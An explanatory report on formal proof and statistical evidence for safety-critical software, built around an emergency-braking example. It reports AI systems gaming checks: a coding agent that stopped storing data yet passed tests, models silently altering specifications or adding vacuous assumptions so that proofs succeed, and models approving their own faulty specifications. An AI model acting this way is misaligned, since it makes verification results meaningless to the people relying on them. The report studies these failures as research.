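# Proving that an AI system does what it is meant to do and no more: formal proof and statistical evidence in safety-critical software

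## What counts as proof and what counts as statistical evidence

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill someone, such as the software that runs an airliner's flight controls, a nuclear reactor's shutdown system or a car's automatic brakes. Under NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), a program is safety-critical if it causes or contributes to a hazardous condition, controls or mitigates one, controls a safety-critical function, limits damage after something goes wrong, or detects and corrects a dangerous state. A program that acts only when another part fails can therefore be as critical as that part.

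NASA defines software assurance as the level of confidence that a program functions as intended and does nothing unintended. Engineers have two main sources of that confidence. A formal proof is a machine-checked argument that a property holds for every input covered by a mathematical model. Statistical evidence is a bound on a failure rate, at a stated confidence, inferred from a sample of tests or real use. The two rest on different assumptions and fail in different ways, so neither is a weaker form of the other.

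### Verification and validation

Formal proof and statistical evidence both start from a specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do under stated conditions. Verification means checking a program against its specification ("you built it right", in NASA's shorthand). Validation means checking that the program serves its intended use, and therefore that the specification was right ("you built the right thing").

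A program can pass verification and fail validation. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells an example that Nancy Leveson published in 1986. A computer controlled a chemical reactor by feeding in small amounts of catalyst. If a fault occurred, it was required to leave all controlled variables as they were. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve. The system engineers had meant that temperature and pressure should stay constant. The programmers had taken "controlled variables" to mean values in the software, such as the valve setting, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. A proof that the program froze its variables after a fault would have succeeded, and tests of the same behaviour would have passed, because both would have checked the program against the programmers' reading of the requirement instead of what the engineers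 meant.

### Why software has a failure rate

Software does not wear out as metal parts and relays do. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, call it "pure design", meaning that every failure is caused by a mistake someone made in designing or writing it. If a program fails once on a given input, including stored values and timing, it will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault.

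That seems to leave no room for probability. Either the program contains a fault or it doesn't, so what could a failure rate of one in a million mean? Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, replies that the objection confuses the fault with the failures it produces. The set of inputs that trigger the fault stays the same, but nobody knows when the next member of that set will turn up. In symbols, let $F$ be the set of inputs on which the program fails, and let $Q(x)$ be the probability that real use presents input $x$. $Q$ is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations a system meets in real use. The probability of failure on one demand is then

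$$p = \sum_{x \in F} Q(x)$$

Nothing about $F$ is random, although the assessor doesn't know what is in it. The randomness comes from $Q$. Engineers state the result per demand for a system that acts only when called upon, and per hour for one that runs continuously. (The protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear plant had a requirement of one failure in 1,000 demands. For airliner flight controls the usual figure is one in a billion flight hours.)

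Because the formula includes $Q$, a failure rate applies to a program in a particular use. Littlewood knew of no way to convert test results from one environment into a prediction for another. A program can also have a low failure rate and still contain many faults. In IBM data that Littlewood reproduces, about a third of the faults in each of nine products would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A program with a thousand such faults would fail only about once in five years.

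Software also lacks the continuity that lets other engineers rely on a small number of tests. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will carry 39, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a very similar one. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that failure-free operation in one context usually doesn't justify a claim about a similar context. Each test case is a sample from a distribution of possible inputs, so the value of a passed test as evidence depends on how the tester selected it.

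Standards bodies differ on how far to trust such figures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one standard that gives no guidance on reliability models because confidence in the available methods was too low. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at its highest integrity level. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the methods the first standard leaves out predict reliability from development data, such as code structure or the rate at which developers found defects, whereas probabilistic testing runs the program itself.

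### A billion tests and one line of proof

When a program reserves memory for $n$ bytes of data, Lean, a programming language and proof checker, adds 24 to the 64-bit whole number $n$ because it needs 24 more bytes for bookkeeping. The function that computes $n + 24$ must return a number larger than $n$.

If a function has finitely many inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives this as an exception to Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A computer that runs a billion tests per second could test every 32-bit input (4.3 billion values) in under five seconds. A 64-bit input has $2^{64}$ possible values, about 18 billion billion, so the same computer would need some 585 years to test them all. Dijkstra's remark fits this case well, because a billion tests would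 cover only about one input in 18 billion.

A proof covers every value at once. In ordinary arithmetic, a one-line proof shows that $n + 24$ is larger than $n$ for every $n$. This is false on a computer that stores $n$ as an unsigned 64-bit number, because a number that passes its maximum starts again from zero. For the 24 largest values of $n$, the sum is between 0 and 23. The proof is valid for whole numbers of unlimited size, but they are the wrong model of the computer's arithmetic. If the model used 64-bit arithmetic, the proof would fail on exactly those 24 values.

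Random testing would almost certainly miss them. If a tester draws a billion values of $n$, with every value equally likely, the chance of hitting one of the 24 is about one in 770 million. If every test passes, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the function fails on fewer than about 3 in a billion inputs drawn the same way. That conclusion is correct (the true figure is about 1.3 in a billion billion), but it gives no protection against a person who chooses $n$ deliberately.

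*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 post, describes an attack on lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any input under a gigabyte gives back the original. The theorems and documentation were removed so that nothing would reveal that the code had proofs, and a Claude agent then looked for faults. Over about 19 hours it made 105,823,818 runs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program automatically varied inputs. It found no memory error in lean-zip's own code, but it found two faults that the proofs did not cover. The part that reads archive files, which had no proofs, accepted whatever size an archive declared and crashed when memory ran out. The second fault appeared with a 156-byte archive that declared the largest possible size. Adding 24 to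 that size overflowed, so Lean reserved about 23 bytes for data that could be far longer.

Every Lean proof assumes that memory code is correct. The code is part of the trusted base, which is everything a proof assumes without checking. The trusted base also includes the specification, the proof checker, the hardware and the world model (the mathematical description of the environment). The 105 million runs are evidence in favor of the proved code, but they don't yield a failure rate, because fuzzers vary inputs to provoke failures and don't follow an operational profile (how often each kind of input occurs in real use).

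### Four claims that people confuse

Discussions of tested or proved software often slide between these claims:

1. Nobody has seen the system fail.
2. Its failure rate is probably below a stated limit.
3. It cannot fail in the model.
4. It cannot fail in the world.

A log is enough to establish that nobody has seen a failure so far. Bounding the failure rate also requires a count of the runs and a reason to think they followed the operational profile. Car makers often cite the miles their vehicles have driven in simulation. Sifakis (2026) objects in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that miles only indicate exposure. They are poor evidence of safety until somebody explains how they correspond to real driving and which situations they covered.

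A system with a bounded failure rate may still fail. At one failure in 10,000 demands, it will fail about a hundred times in a million demands. The claim that a system cannot fail in the model is of a different kind, and *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) builds on this difference. Littlewood and Rushby consider a safety system with two channels, either of which can bring the plant to a safe state. One channel is conventional software that presumably contains faults, so it supports only a claim of reliability. The other is so simple, and its designers have analysed it so extensively, that they can plausibly claim it is perfect. A perfect channel would never fail, however many demands it received, but this one may not be perfect, so Littlewood and Rushby call it "possibly perfect".

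A proof that a system cannot fail in the model applies to the world only if the model matches the processor, the sensors and the traffic, which we have to check by observation. For $n + 24$, the mismatch covered 24 values and was in code that every user of Lean relied on. At most, a proof shows that this kind of failure does not happen in a system in use if the trusted base is as assumed. Much of the evidence for that assumption has to come from tests, so a proved system still needs testing, though the tests should focus more on the assumptions than on the proved code.

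### What a learned component changes

A learned component is a part, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Researchers in formal methods describe verification as a question with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property the system should have in that environment. All three fit in a sentence for $n + 24$, but each is hard to specify for a network that detects pedestrians in camera images.

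Anyone who opens the file can read the network's numbers, often millions of them, which together define its output exactly. But none of them corresponds to a design decision that a reviewer could check, and there are far too many possible inputs to enumerate. There are $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits ($2^{64}$ has twenty). If the model of the environment lets other road users do anything at all, some of them can always cause a collision, so no proof can succeed. The model therefore has to restrict what they do, and the proof then covers only streets where people keep to the restriction.

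The property is hard to state formally because nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian. Developers use labelled images instead, which give the right answer only for the images in the set. One alternative is to specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object, and derive from that what the detector must get right.

Sifakis makes a related distinction between technical systems, whose outputs can be checked against a mathematical predicate, and non-technical ones, whose outputs a person has to interpret. A program can check whether a temperature is below 24 degrees by comparing two numbers, but checking whether Paris is the capital of France takes knowledge of the world. Sifakis counts autonomous vehicles as technical systems. That seems right for the vehicle as a whole, since its distance from an obstacle is a number, but less so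 for the detector inside it.

Sifakis is pessimistic about both proof and testing for such systems. Researchers have proved restricted properties of networks, for example that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged, but Sifakis sees no basis in these results for verifying the safety of a whole system. Engineers can measure how many branches of ordinary code their tests have exercised, but exercising a network's neurons doesn't show which traffic situations the tests have covered. Testers also can't assume that a system that passes hard tests will pass easier ones, because in simulation, AI driving agents that got through a complex scenario have failed in a simpler one.

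The case against proof looks stronger than the case against testing. Coverage measures and worst-case scenarios are ways of choosing tests, and a statistical bound can be calculated without either. The formula for $p$ holds for a network as it does for written code, provided that somebody can recognise a failure. The precision of a sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the space it comes from, which undermines Sifakis's further argument that random testing cannot suffice because there are so many possible scenarios. The main obstacles to testing are that the sample has to resemble actual traffic, including rare hazards, and that critical systems need failure rates around $10^{-8}$ per hour, which would take an enormous amount of driving to confirm.

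*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, lists similar limits. Formal verification gives guarantees but scales badly, and it often cannot handle properties that concern the meaning of an image or a sentence. Statistical verification suits uncertain systems better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Monitoring a system while it runs is also difficult, because the right answer is usually not available then for comparison.

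Shaw, whose main concern is generative AI, would replace the goal of correctness with confidence that software is fit for its purpose. Engineers would decide for each project which properties matter and how much confidence each one needs. They would record each property, its value, how credible the value is, and where it came from. Readers could then tell a proved property from a measured failure rate in the same record. Shaw also calls the statistical basis of machine learning "unsound", arguing that it does not permit rigorous reasoning. That goes too far for failure rates, because the bound on $n + 24$ was rigorous for inputs drawn the way the tester drew them, though it did not cover inputs chosen by an attacker. Shaw is more persuasive in complaining that software engineers still have no broad catalogue of assurance techniques that would let them compare cost, coverage and the confidence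 each one gives.

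## Writing down what the system must do and must not do

A car that brakes by itself for pedestrians can fail in two ways. It can keep going when someone is in front of it (a missed action), or it can brake hard when the road ahead is clear, so that the car behind runs into it (a wrong action). A specification has to exclude both, and the two exclusions have different logical forms.

### Safety and liveness

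Leslie Lamport introduced the two forms in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. "The brakes never come on while the path is clear" is a safety property. "If a pedestrian is in the path, the brakes eventually come on" is a liveness property. (The word "safety" has no connection with injury here. "The program never prints a negative number" is a safety property too.)

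Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the definitions exact in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that have it. A set $P$ is a safety property if every run outside $P$ has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a run in $P$. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run in $P$. A recording of a test can therefore show that a system violated a safety property, because the bad event is on the recording, but it can't show that the system violated a liveness property, because the required event might still have happened after the recording stopped.

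Their theorem is that every property of a system's runs is a conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof is short. For any property $P$, let $S$ contain every run whose finite beginnings all have some continuation in $P$. $S$ is a safety property, because a run outside $S$ has a beginning with no continuation in $P$, and every other run with that beginning is outside $S$ as well. Let $L$ contain every run in $P$ and every run outside $S$. $L$ is a liveness property, because any finite beginning either has a continuation in $P$ or has only continuations outside $S$, and $L$ contains both. Every run in $P$ is in both sets, and a run in both sets must be in $P$, so

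$$P = S \cap L$$

One example is the requirement that once the brakes come on, they stay on until the car stops, and that the car does stop. The safety part is that the brakes never release while the car is moving, and the liveness part is that the car eventually stops.

Leaving out the liveness part is dangerous because a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property that restricts only its own actions. For example, a car with its brakes disconnected meets the requirement never to brake on a clear road. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed the tests.

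A pure liveness requirement does little to protect a pedestrian, though, because a car that eventually brakes meets it even if it brakes ten seconds after the collision. Engineers therefore set a deadline, such as 0.5 seconds. The deadline makes the requirement a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, since half a second without braking is a bad event that nothing later can undo. Tests can then detect a violation, and a system that does nothing no longer passes.

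Some safety properties apply to all software. Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, calls these universal properties and contrasts them with rules that belong to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Proving that a program is free of memory errors requires no new specification, so such properties are suitable for proof in bulk. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes machine-written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The rules for a braking system are all specific to one program, and violations of such rules are harder to find automatically. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as conflicts with a program's implicit rules. These bugs rarely cause the crashes that automated tools look for.

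### Excluding everything else

A list of forbidden events covers only the events that people thought of when writing it. Engineers have four main ways to restrict events not on the list: frame conditions, non-interference, tracing and structural coverage.

A frame condition lists what a piece of code may change and requires everything else to stay the same. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, give an example in ACSL, a specification language for C programs. Their function returns $2n(n-1)+1$, the number of cells in a certain diamond shape. Its specification fixes the returned value and adds `assigns \nothing`, which requires the verifier to prove that the function changes nothing in the rest of the program's memory. Without that clause, a function that returned the right number but also erased the brake settings would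 pass verification. A frame condition for a brake controller might allow it to change only the brake command and its own timer.

Frame conditions are limited because "everything else" covers only what is in the model. The rule about controlled variables in Leveson's chemical reactor was a frame condition, and the programmers applied it only to values in the software.

Non-interference restricts influence. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982, in work on computer security, as the requirement that what one group of users does has no effect on what another group can observe. In a car, the music player should have no influence on the brakes. If $x$ stands for the driving inputs, $m$ and $m'$ for any two sequences of inputs to the music player, and $B$ for the resulting brake commands, the requirement is

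$$B(x, m) = B(x, m') \quad \text{for all } x, m, m'$$

This definition compares two runs, so it isn't a property of individual runs in Alpern and Schneider's sense, and their theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem doesn't cover failure rates either, because a single run has no failure rate. The definition also has to include timing, because if the music player and the brakes share a processor, a busy music player could delay a brake command without changing its value.

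Tracing means linking each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. Code that traces to no requirement may do something nobody asked for. Structural coverage analysis checks those links. Testers derive their tests from the requirements alone, run them, and record which parts of the code ran. If some code never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. In aviation, coverage is therefore used to search for unintended function as well as to measure how thorough the tests are.

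That search finds extra code, but not extra behaviour in code the system needs. A single test runs every line of the function that computes $n + 24$, so coverage reaches 100% and the overflow goes unnoticed. A neural network is an extreme case. In a typical image network, one image runs practically all the instructions, and the millions of numbers all trace back to a single requirement, "detect pedestrians". Engineers therefore learn next to nothing about unwanted behaviour inside a network from tracing and coverage. Frame conditions and non-interference remain useful because engineers can impose them at the network's boundary, by limiting what its output can affect in the rest of the system.

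Aviation engineers have tried to reduce the whole problem to three statements, the Overarching Properties, which C. Michael Holloway of NASA explains in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019). Intent holds if the behaviour the developers defined correctly and completely describes the behaviour people want. Correctness holds if, under foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation does what the developers defined. Innocuity holds if any part of the implementation that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

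Innocuity is weaker than "and no more" because it allows extra functions whose effects are acceptable. This is realistic, since most large systems contain code that a given product never uses. Innocuity also concerns parts that the definition doesn't require. The pedestrian detector is required, so if it also reacts to shadows, innocuity offers little protection. Any protection has to come from correctness, which depends on somebody having written down when the car must not brake.

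Deciding what a system is meant to do requires deciding whose wishes count. In the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of AI safety research priorities that Dawn Song, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues prepared with more than 100 conference participants, validation concerns the needs of "the user, developer, or society". For automatic brakes these needs conflict, because the pedestrian wants the car to brake whenever there is doubt and the driver behind does not.

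### An emergency-braking system

The example for the rest of the report is a car with a camera, a neural network that detects pedestrians, and ordinary software that applies the brakes. The car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h). It needs up to 0.5 seconds to react and then slows down at 7.5 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. With speed $v$, reaction time $t$ and deceleration $a$, its stopping distance is

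$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 15 \times 0.5 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 7.5} = 7.5 + 15 = 22.5 \text{ metres}$$

The specification has two requirements:

- Must brake: if a pedestrian is in the car's path 22.5 m ahead, the car starts full braking within 0.5 seconds.
- Must not brake: while the path is clear, the system never brakes at more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²).

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking uses the same 0.25 g figure in its tests for false braking. A separate decision sets numerical limits on how often the system may break each requirement.

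A car could satisfy the must-brake requirement by braking all the time, or the must-not-brake requirement by never braking, but either car would be useless. To satisfy both requirements, a car has to distinguish situations where it must brake from those where it must not.

The numbers leave no margin. If braking starts after 0.6 seconds instead of 0.5, the car has only 13.5 m left and hits the pedestrian at 4.7 m/s, or 17 km/h. On a wet road, where it could brake at only 5 m/s², it would need 30 m to stop. The specification should therefore include "dry road" among its operating conditions, the declared limits (roads, weather, users, tasks) within which a claim about the system applies.

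Even this small specification has gaps. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead. The car can't stop in time, and the must-brake requirement doesn't apply, so a system that didn't brake at all would meet the specification. Yet braking after 0.5 seconds would reduce the impact speed from 15 m/s to 10.6 m/s. Someone has to notice this gap and add a requirement, because no proof about the existing two requirements would reveal it.

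### What counts as a pedestrian

Instruments can measure distance, speed and deceleration, but "pedestrian" is harder to define. People may disagree about whether it includes someone in a wheelchair, someone on a scooter, or a life-size photograph on the back of a bus. On test tracks the pedestrian is usually a dummy, so a system that responded only to real people would fail the tests.

Labelled images are the most direct substitute developers have for a mathematical definition of a pedestrian, because they record human judgements about what counts as one. A statistical bound from these images puts an upper limit on how often the network disagrees with the labellers on similar images. If the labellers missed a pedestrian in a dark coat, the specification is wrong for that image, and a network that also misses the pedestrian is counted as correct.

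Local robustness avoids some of this. For a network $f$, an image $x$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, it requires

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

In words, the output must stay the same if no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. This statement is precise enough to prove, but it doesn't require $f(x)$ to be right, so a network that outputs "pedestrian" for every image counts as robust. The changes it covers also poorly match those that happen on a road. When a pedestrian takes one step to the left, some pixels change from coat to background, usually by far more than $\varepsilon$.

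A third substitute is a property of the whole vehicle, such as "the car stops before it reaches any object taller than 30 cm in its path". This doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, and height and distance are measurable. Engineers can also derive requirements for the detector from it. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up pressure, the camera and software have 0.3 seconds. If the detector can overestimate a distance by 2 m, the car has to react at a reading of 24.5 m. The drawback is that the car also stops for an empty cardboard box. Nor does the property require the car to slow down for a child at the kerb who is about to run into the road, because predicting that depends on recognising a child.

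The whole-vehicle property is the best of the three targets for proof because most of its terms are physical quantities. It still requires labelled data. Whether the detector reports every object within 0.3 seconds depends on the cameras and streets, so someone has to check this by comparing the detector's output with the true positions of objects in recorded scenes.

### Checking the specification itself

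A verifier takes the specification as given, so errors in it need separate checks. One is a check for vacuity, where a property holds for a trivial reason. Verification researchers write $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$ for the claim that if the input satisfies $P$ and the program $C$ finishes, the output satisfies $Q$. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that every program meets this claim if $P$ is never true or $Q$ is always true.

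The world model can make a proof vacuous. Suppose the model assumes that no car exceeds an urban speed limit of 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. The must-brake requirement applies at 15 m/s, so its condition never arises in the model, and the proof succeeds even for a car with its brakes disconnected. In *Towards Reliable LLM-Assisted Verification Artifact Generation in EDA*, Qayyum, Ul Ain and colleagues list assumptions that exclude the interesting behaviour as one cause of vacuity, along with triggers that the system can't reach and parts of a property that don't affect the result. They cite older findings that a significant fraction of properties could pass vacuously in early verification runs on new hardware designs.

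A verifier can check whether a specification is vacuous by trying to prove that $P$ is always false or that $Q$ is always true. When Wang, Jiang and colleagues did this for 7,081 machine-written specifications whose programs had passed verification, they flagged only 104. This check can't detect a specification that requires something but not enough. In one of their examples, a function should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The specification required the result to have the minimum length but left out that it must come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and pass.

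Engineers can expose such omissions by deliberately inserting a fault into a working system. If the checks still pass, they are too weak to exclude that fault. Houngninou and colleagues (2026), in *Verify the Verifier*, inserted 564 faults into four components of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. In 68 cases the fault changed the design's behaviour and the tests exercised it, yet every test passed. The researchers used a language model to help compare recordings of the passing tests with the specification, and confirmed that 41 of the 68 faults violated it. For each of the 41, they had a formal property that a verifier proved for the original design and that failed on the broken one.

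For the braking system, an engineer might build one version that starts braking after 0.6 seconds, one that brakes at 0.3 g on a clear road, and one that brakes correctly but also unlocks the doors. The two requirements rule out the late braking and the false braking but allow the doors to unlock, so the specification needs a frame condition.

Examples with known answers are cheaper, provided that some of them are examples the specification must reject. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate this with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the number 20 first occurs at position 1, counting from zero. Each of four faulty specifications fails on a different kind of example:

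| Kind of example | What the faulty specification does |
|---|---|
| Valid input | Rejects the list because it contains repeated numbers |
| Invalid input | Accepts the unsorted list 3, 2, 3 |
| Correct output | Rejects "not found" when the number is 24 |
| Wrong output | Accepts position 3 for the number 20 |

Good examples of what a specification should reject are hard to invent. Agarwal and colleagues took many of theirs from a programming-contest site where competitors write inputs to break each other's solutions. Examples can also fail to show that a specification demands too much. Wang, Jiang and colleagues made 943 known changes to correct specifications, and their example sets detected 771. The sets detected none of the 72 changes that demanded more of the output than the original specification, because the program that supplied the correct outputs happened to meet the extra demand.

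### Specifications written by AI

AI systems that write code and proofs together increasingly write the specifications too. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows that a verifier's approval can then guarantee very little. The team rebuilt another group's system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on 164 short programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs came with a guarantee that referred to a separately defined specification, and 94.7% came with no guarantee about the output at all. The sample in the prompt also contained no such guarantee, so the result is stronger evidence against the acceptance rate as a measure than against the model. Guarantees that do refer to a specification can also be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues built a system that requires the reference, and between 11% and 15% of its verified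 programs still failed hidden tests.

The example sets of Agarwal and colleagues measure more directly whether a specification matches what the user asked for. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every example for 77.8% of 581 contest problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 77% without the examples that a specification must reject. Writing the specification was often harder for this model than writing the program. It solved 153 of 187 problems in Python where its specification was wrong.

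In data from Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 42.3% of the accepted specifications passed checks for vacuity, for behaviour on examples and for agreement with a reference. That figure probably understates their quality, because more than half of the flagged specifications were flagged only because an attempt to prove agreement failed, which doesn't show that they differ from the reference. The models were also older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4, and newer systems solve nearly all the problems in some of the simpler benchmarks. A review of 61 suspicious references found likely defects in 36 of them.

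*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that 92% of the machine-written input and output conditions preserved the intended behaviour, but only 31.4% of the programs verified. VeriFast, a verifier for programs with complicated memory use, needs many auxiliary statements about memory, and a mistake in those makes the proof fail. Such a failure wastes time, whereas a specification that is too weak lets a faulty program through.

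The most worrying case for safety is a model that is given faulty code when it writes the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave three models a written requirement and a program that didn't meet it, without revealing that the program was wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail. The researchers could classify the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the 903 wrong programs. The true share may be higher, since they left 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications unclassified, many of them probably too complex for their method, and they had switched off the models' reasoning modes. GPT-5.5's specifications let 33 wrong programs pass, 27 because the specification copied the program's error and 6 because it was too weak to catch the error.

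Wang, Chen and colleagues tried to remedy this by having the model work out the input and output conditions from the requirement before it saw the code, but across the three models the success rate on wrong programs stayed at 25%. It rose to 29% when they added rounds of revision in which a second model judged whether the specification still matched the requirement, although the revisions made GPT-5.5's result slightly worse.

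Models can also repair an error without mentioning it. *FaithformBench* (Cornish and colleagues, 2026) gave translation systems false mathematical steps to write in formal notation. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) retells one case, in which the step was "$3^x = 5$, so $3^{x+2} = 51$" and the right answer was 45. One system declared $x$ to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the condition is never true and the false step becomes provable. *FaithformBench* found high rates of silent correction in every model trained specially for translation, and much lower rates in general-purpose models. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, experts judged that the translation had changed the meaning of 2% of correct steps and 18% of incorrect ones. A common cause was a loop that kept revising the formal version until it compiled, and so removed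 the student's mistake.

Software engineers encounter the same habit. The newsletter Computer Things describes asking Claude to fix errors in a specification of concurrent processes. When the error was a race condition, where the result depends on which process acts first, Claude often proposed permitting race conditions or assuming that they never occur. For the braking system, the equivalent would be a specification that allows late braking, or a world model in which nobody steps into the road.

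Ambiguity may be harder still, because the right response is to ask what was meant. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) removed the context from 146 mathematical statements. When the missing context made it impossible to tell whether a formal version was faithful, a model called Astra recognised the problem only 28.2% of the time. The phrase "in the car's path" is similarly ambiguous until somebody specifies how wide the path is and whether it bends with the road.

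A second model can miss errors when it reviews a specification. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge 191 of its own specifications that had each failed on at least one example, and it approved 49 of them. The examples caught all 191 only because people had already decided which answers were right.

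## Setting separate limits for wrong actions and missed actions

No combination of camera and neural network will meet the braking specification every time, so engineers have to decide how often the car may fail to brake for a pedestrian and how often it may brake on a clear road.

### From a hazard to a number

A hazard analysis begins with an accident that people want to prevent and works back to the failures that could cause it. Society must judge how much risk to allow, as Littlewood points out, and regulators usually make that judgement. The remaining work is mostly dividing the allowed risk among the failures.

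Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is an example. When regulators worked it out, airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. That left $10^{-7}$ per hour for all the systems on a new aircraft. The regulators assumed that about 100 different failures could each destroy it, and gave each an equal share:

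$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}$$

The number of failures a per-demand limit allows over time depends on how often demands arise. If a reactor needed an emergency shutdown once a year, the Sizewell B requirement of one failure in 1,000 demands would allow one failed shutdown in 1,000 years.

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, with a range of failure rates for each kind of system:

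| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The per-demand column applies to systems that are called on to act at most once a year. A year has nearly 10,000 hours, which roughly accounts for the factor of 10,000 between the columns.

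When parts back each other up, engineers use a fault tree to combine their failure rates. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives an example in which the system fails if part C fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup's failure rate is $10^{-2}$ and C's is $10^{-5}$. Analysts often enter an implausibly low figure for software, such as $10^{-31}$, which makes C seem to account for practically all the risk. If the evidence supports only $10^{-2}$ for the software, the software and its backup fail together at a rate of $10^{-4}$ (assuming independent failures), ten times C's rate. Engineers who trusted the first figure would have spent their effort on C instead of on the software and its backup.

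The levels in IEC 61508 limit only dangerous failures. The standard counts a needless shutdown as a safe failure, because the plant ends up in a safe state. This is reasonable for most reactors, where a false alarm mainly costs money, but not for a car in traffic, where hard braking on a clear road can injure people. Ashmore makes a similar point about monitoring software that can request a "make safe" action. Testers may be able to try every input that should trigger the request, but the safety argument must also cover unnecessary requests.

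### Two limits for the braking system

Suppose that regulators allow each kind of braking error to cause one serious injury in two million driving hours, or $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. Suppose also that a real emergency, in which the system must brake for a pedestrian, occurs once in 20,000 driving hours, and that every missed emergency causes a serious injury. False braking is less dangerous, so let one false braking in 100 seriously injure someone in the car behind. (All these figures are for illustration.) If $m$ is the probability of missing an emergency and $f$ is the number of false brakings per hour, then

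$$\frac{m}{20{,}000} \le 5 \times 10^{-7} \;\Rightarrow\; m \le \frac{1}{100}, \qquad \frac{f}{100} \le 5 \times 10^{-7} \;\Rightarrow\; f \le \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

The car may miss at most one emergency in 100, and it may brake falsely at most once in 20,000 hours. The limit on misses is per demand because the car can miss an emergency only when there is one. The limit on false braking is per hour because the car can brake falsely at any moment.

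Developers usually measure a detector's errors per decision, which can make a bad system look good. This car makes ten decisions a second, so it makes $20{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 10$ = 720 million decisions for each real emergency. A false-braking rate of $10^{-7}$ per decision therefore produces 72 false brakings for each real emergency, or one every 278 hours, which is about once a year for a typical driver. Even if the car brakes in 99% of real emergencies, only about 1.4% of its brakings are justified. To stay within the limit, its false-braking rate has to be below $1.4 \times 10^{-9}$ per decision.

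This is a base-rate effect. When the event a detector looks for is extremely rare, even a tiny error rate on ordinary cases produces more false alarms than real detections. This rarity also makes overall accuracy useless as a measure, since a car that never brakes is right in more than 99.9999998% of its decisions.

### Moving the threshold

The detector gives each situation a score, and the car brakes if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false braking but increases misses. Suppose, for example, that scores on a clear road follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that scores in emergencies follow the same curve centred on 7.53. Real scores rarely follow a bell curve so far from the mean, but raising the threshold has the same two effects on any detector that makes both kinds of error.

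| Threshold | Emergencies missed | False brakings per real emergency | Serious injuries per real emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.44 | 0.1% | 3,300 | 33 |
| 5.20 | 1% | 72 | 0.73 |
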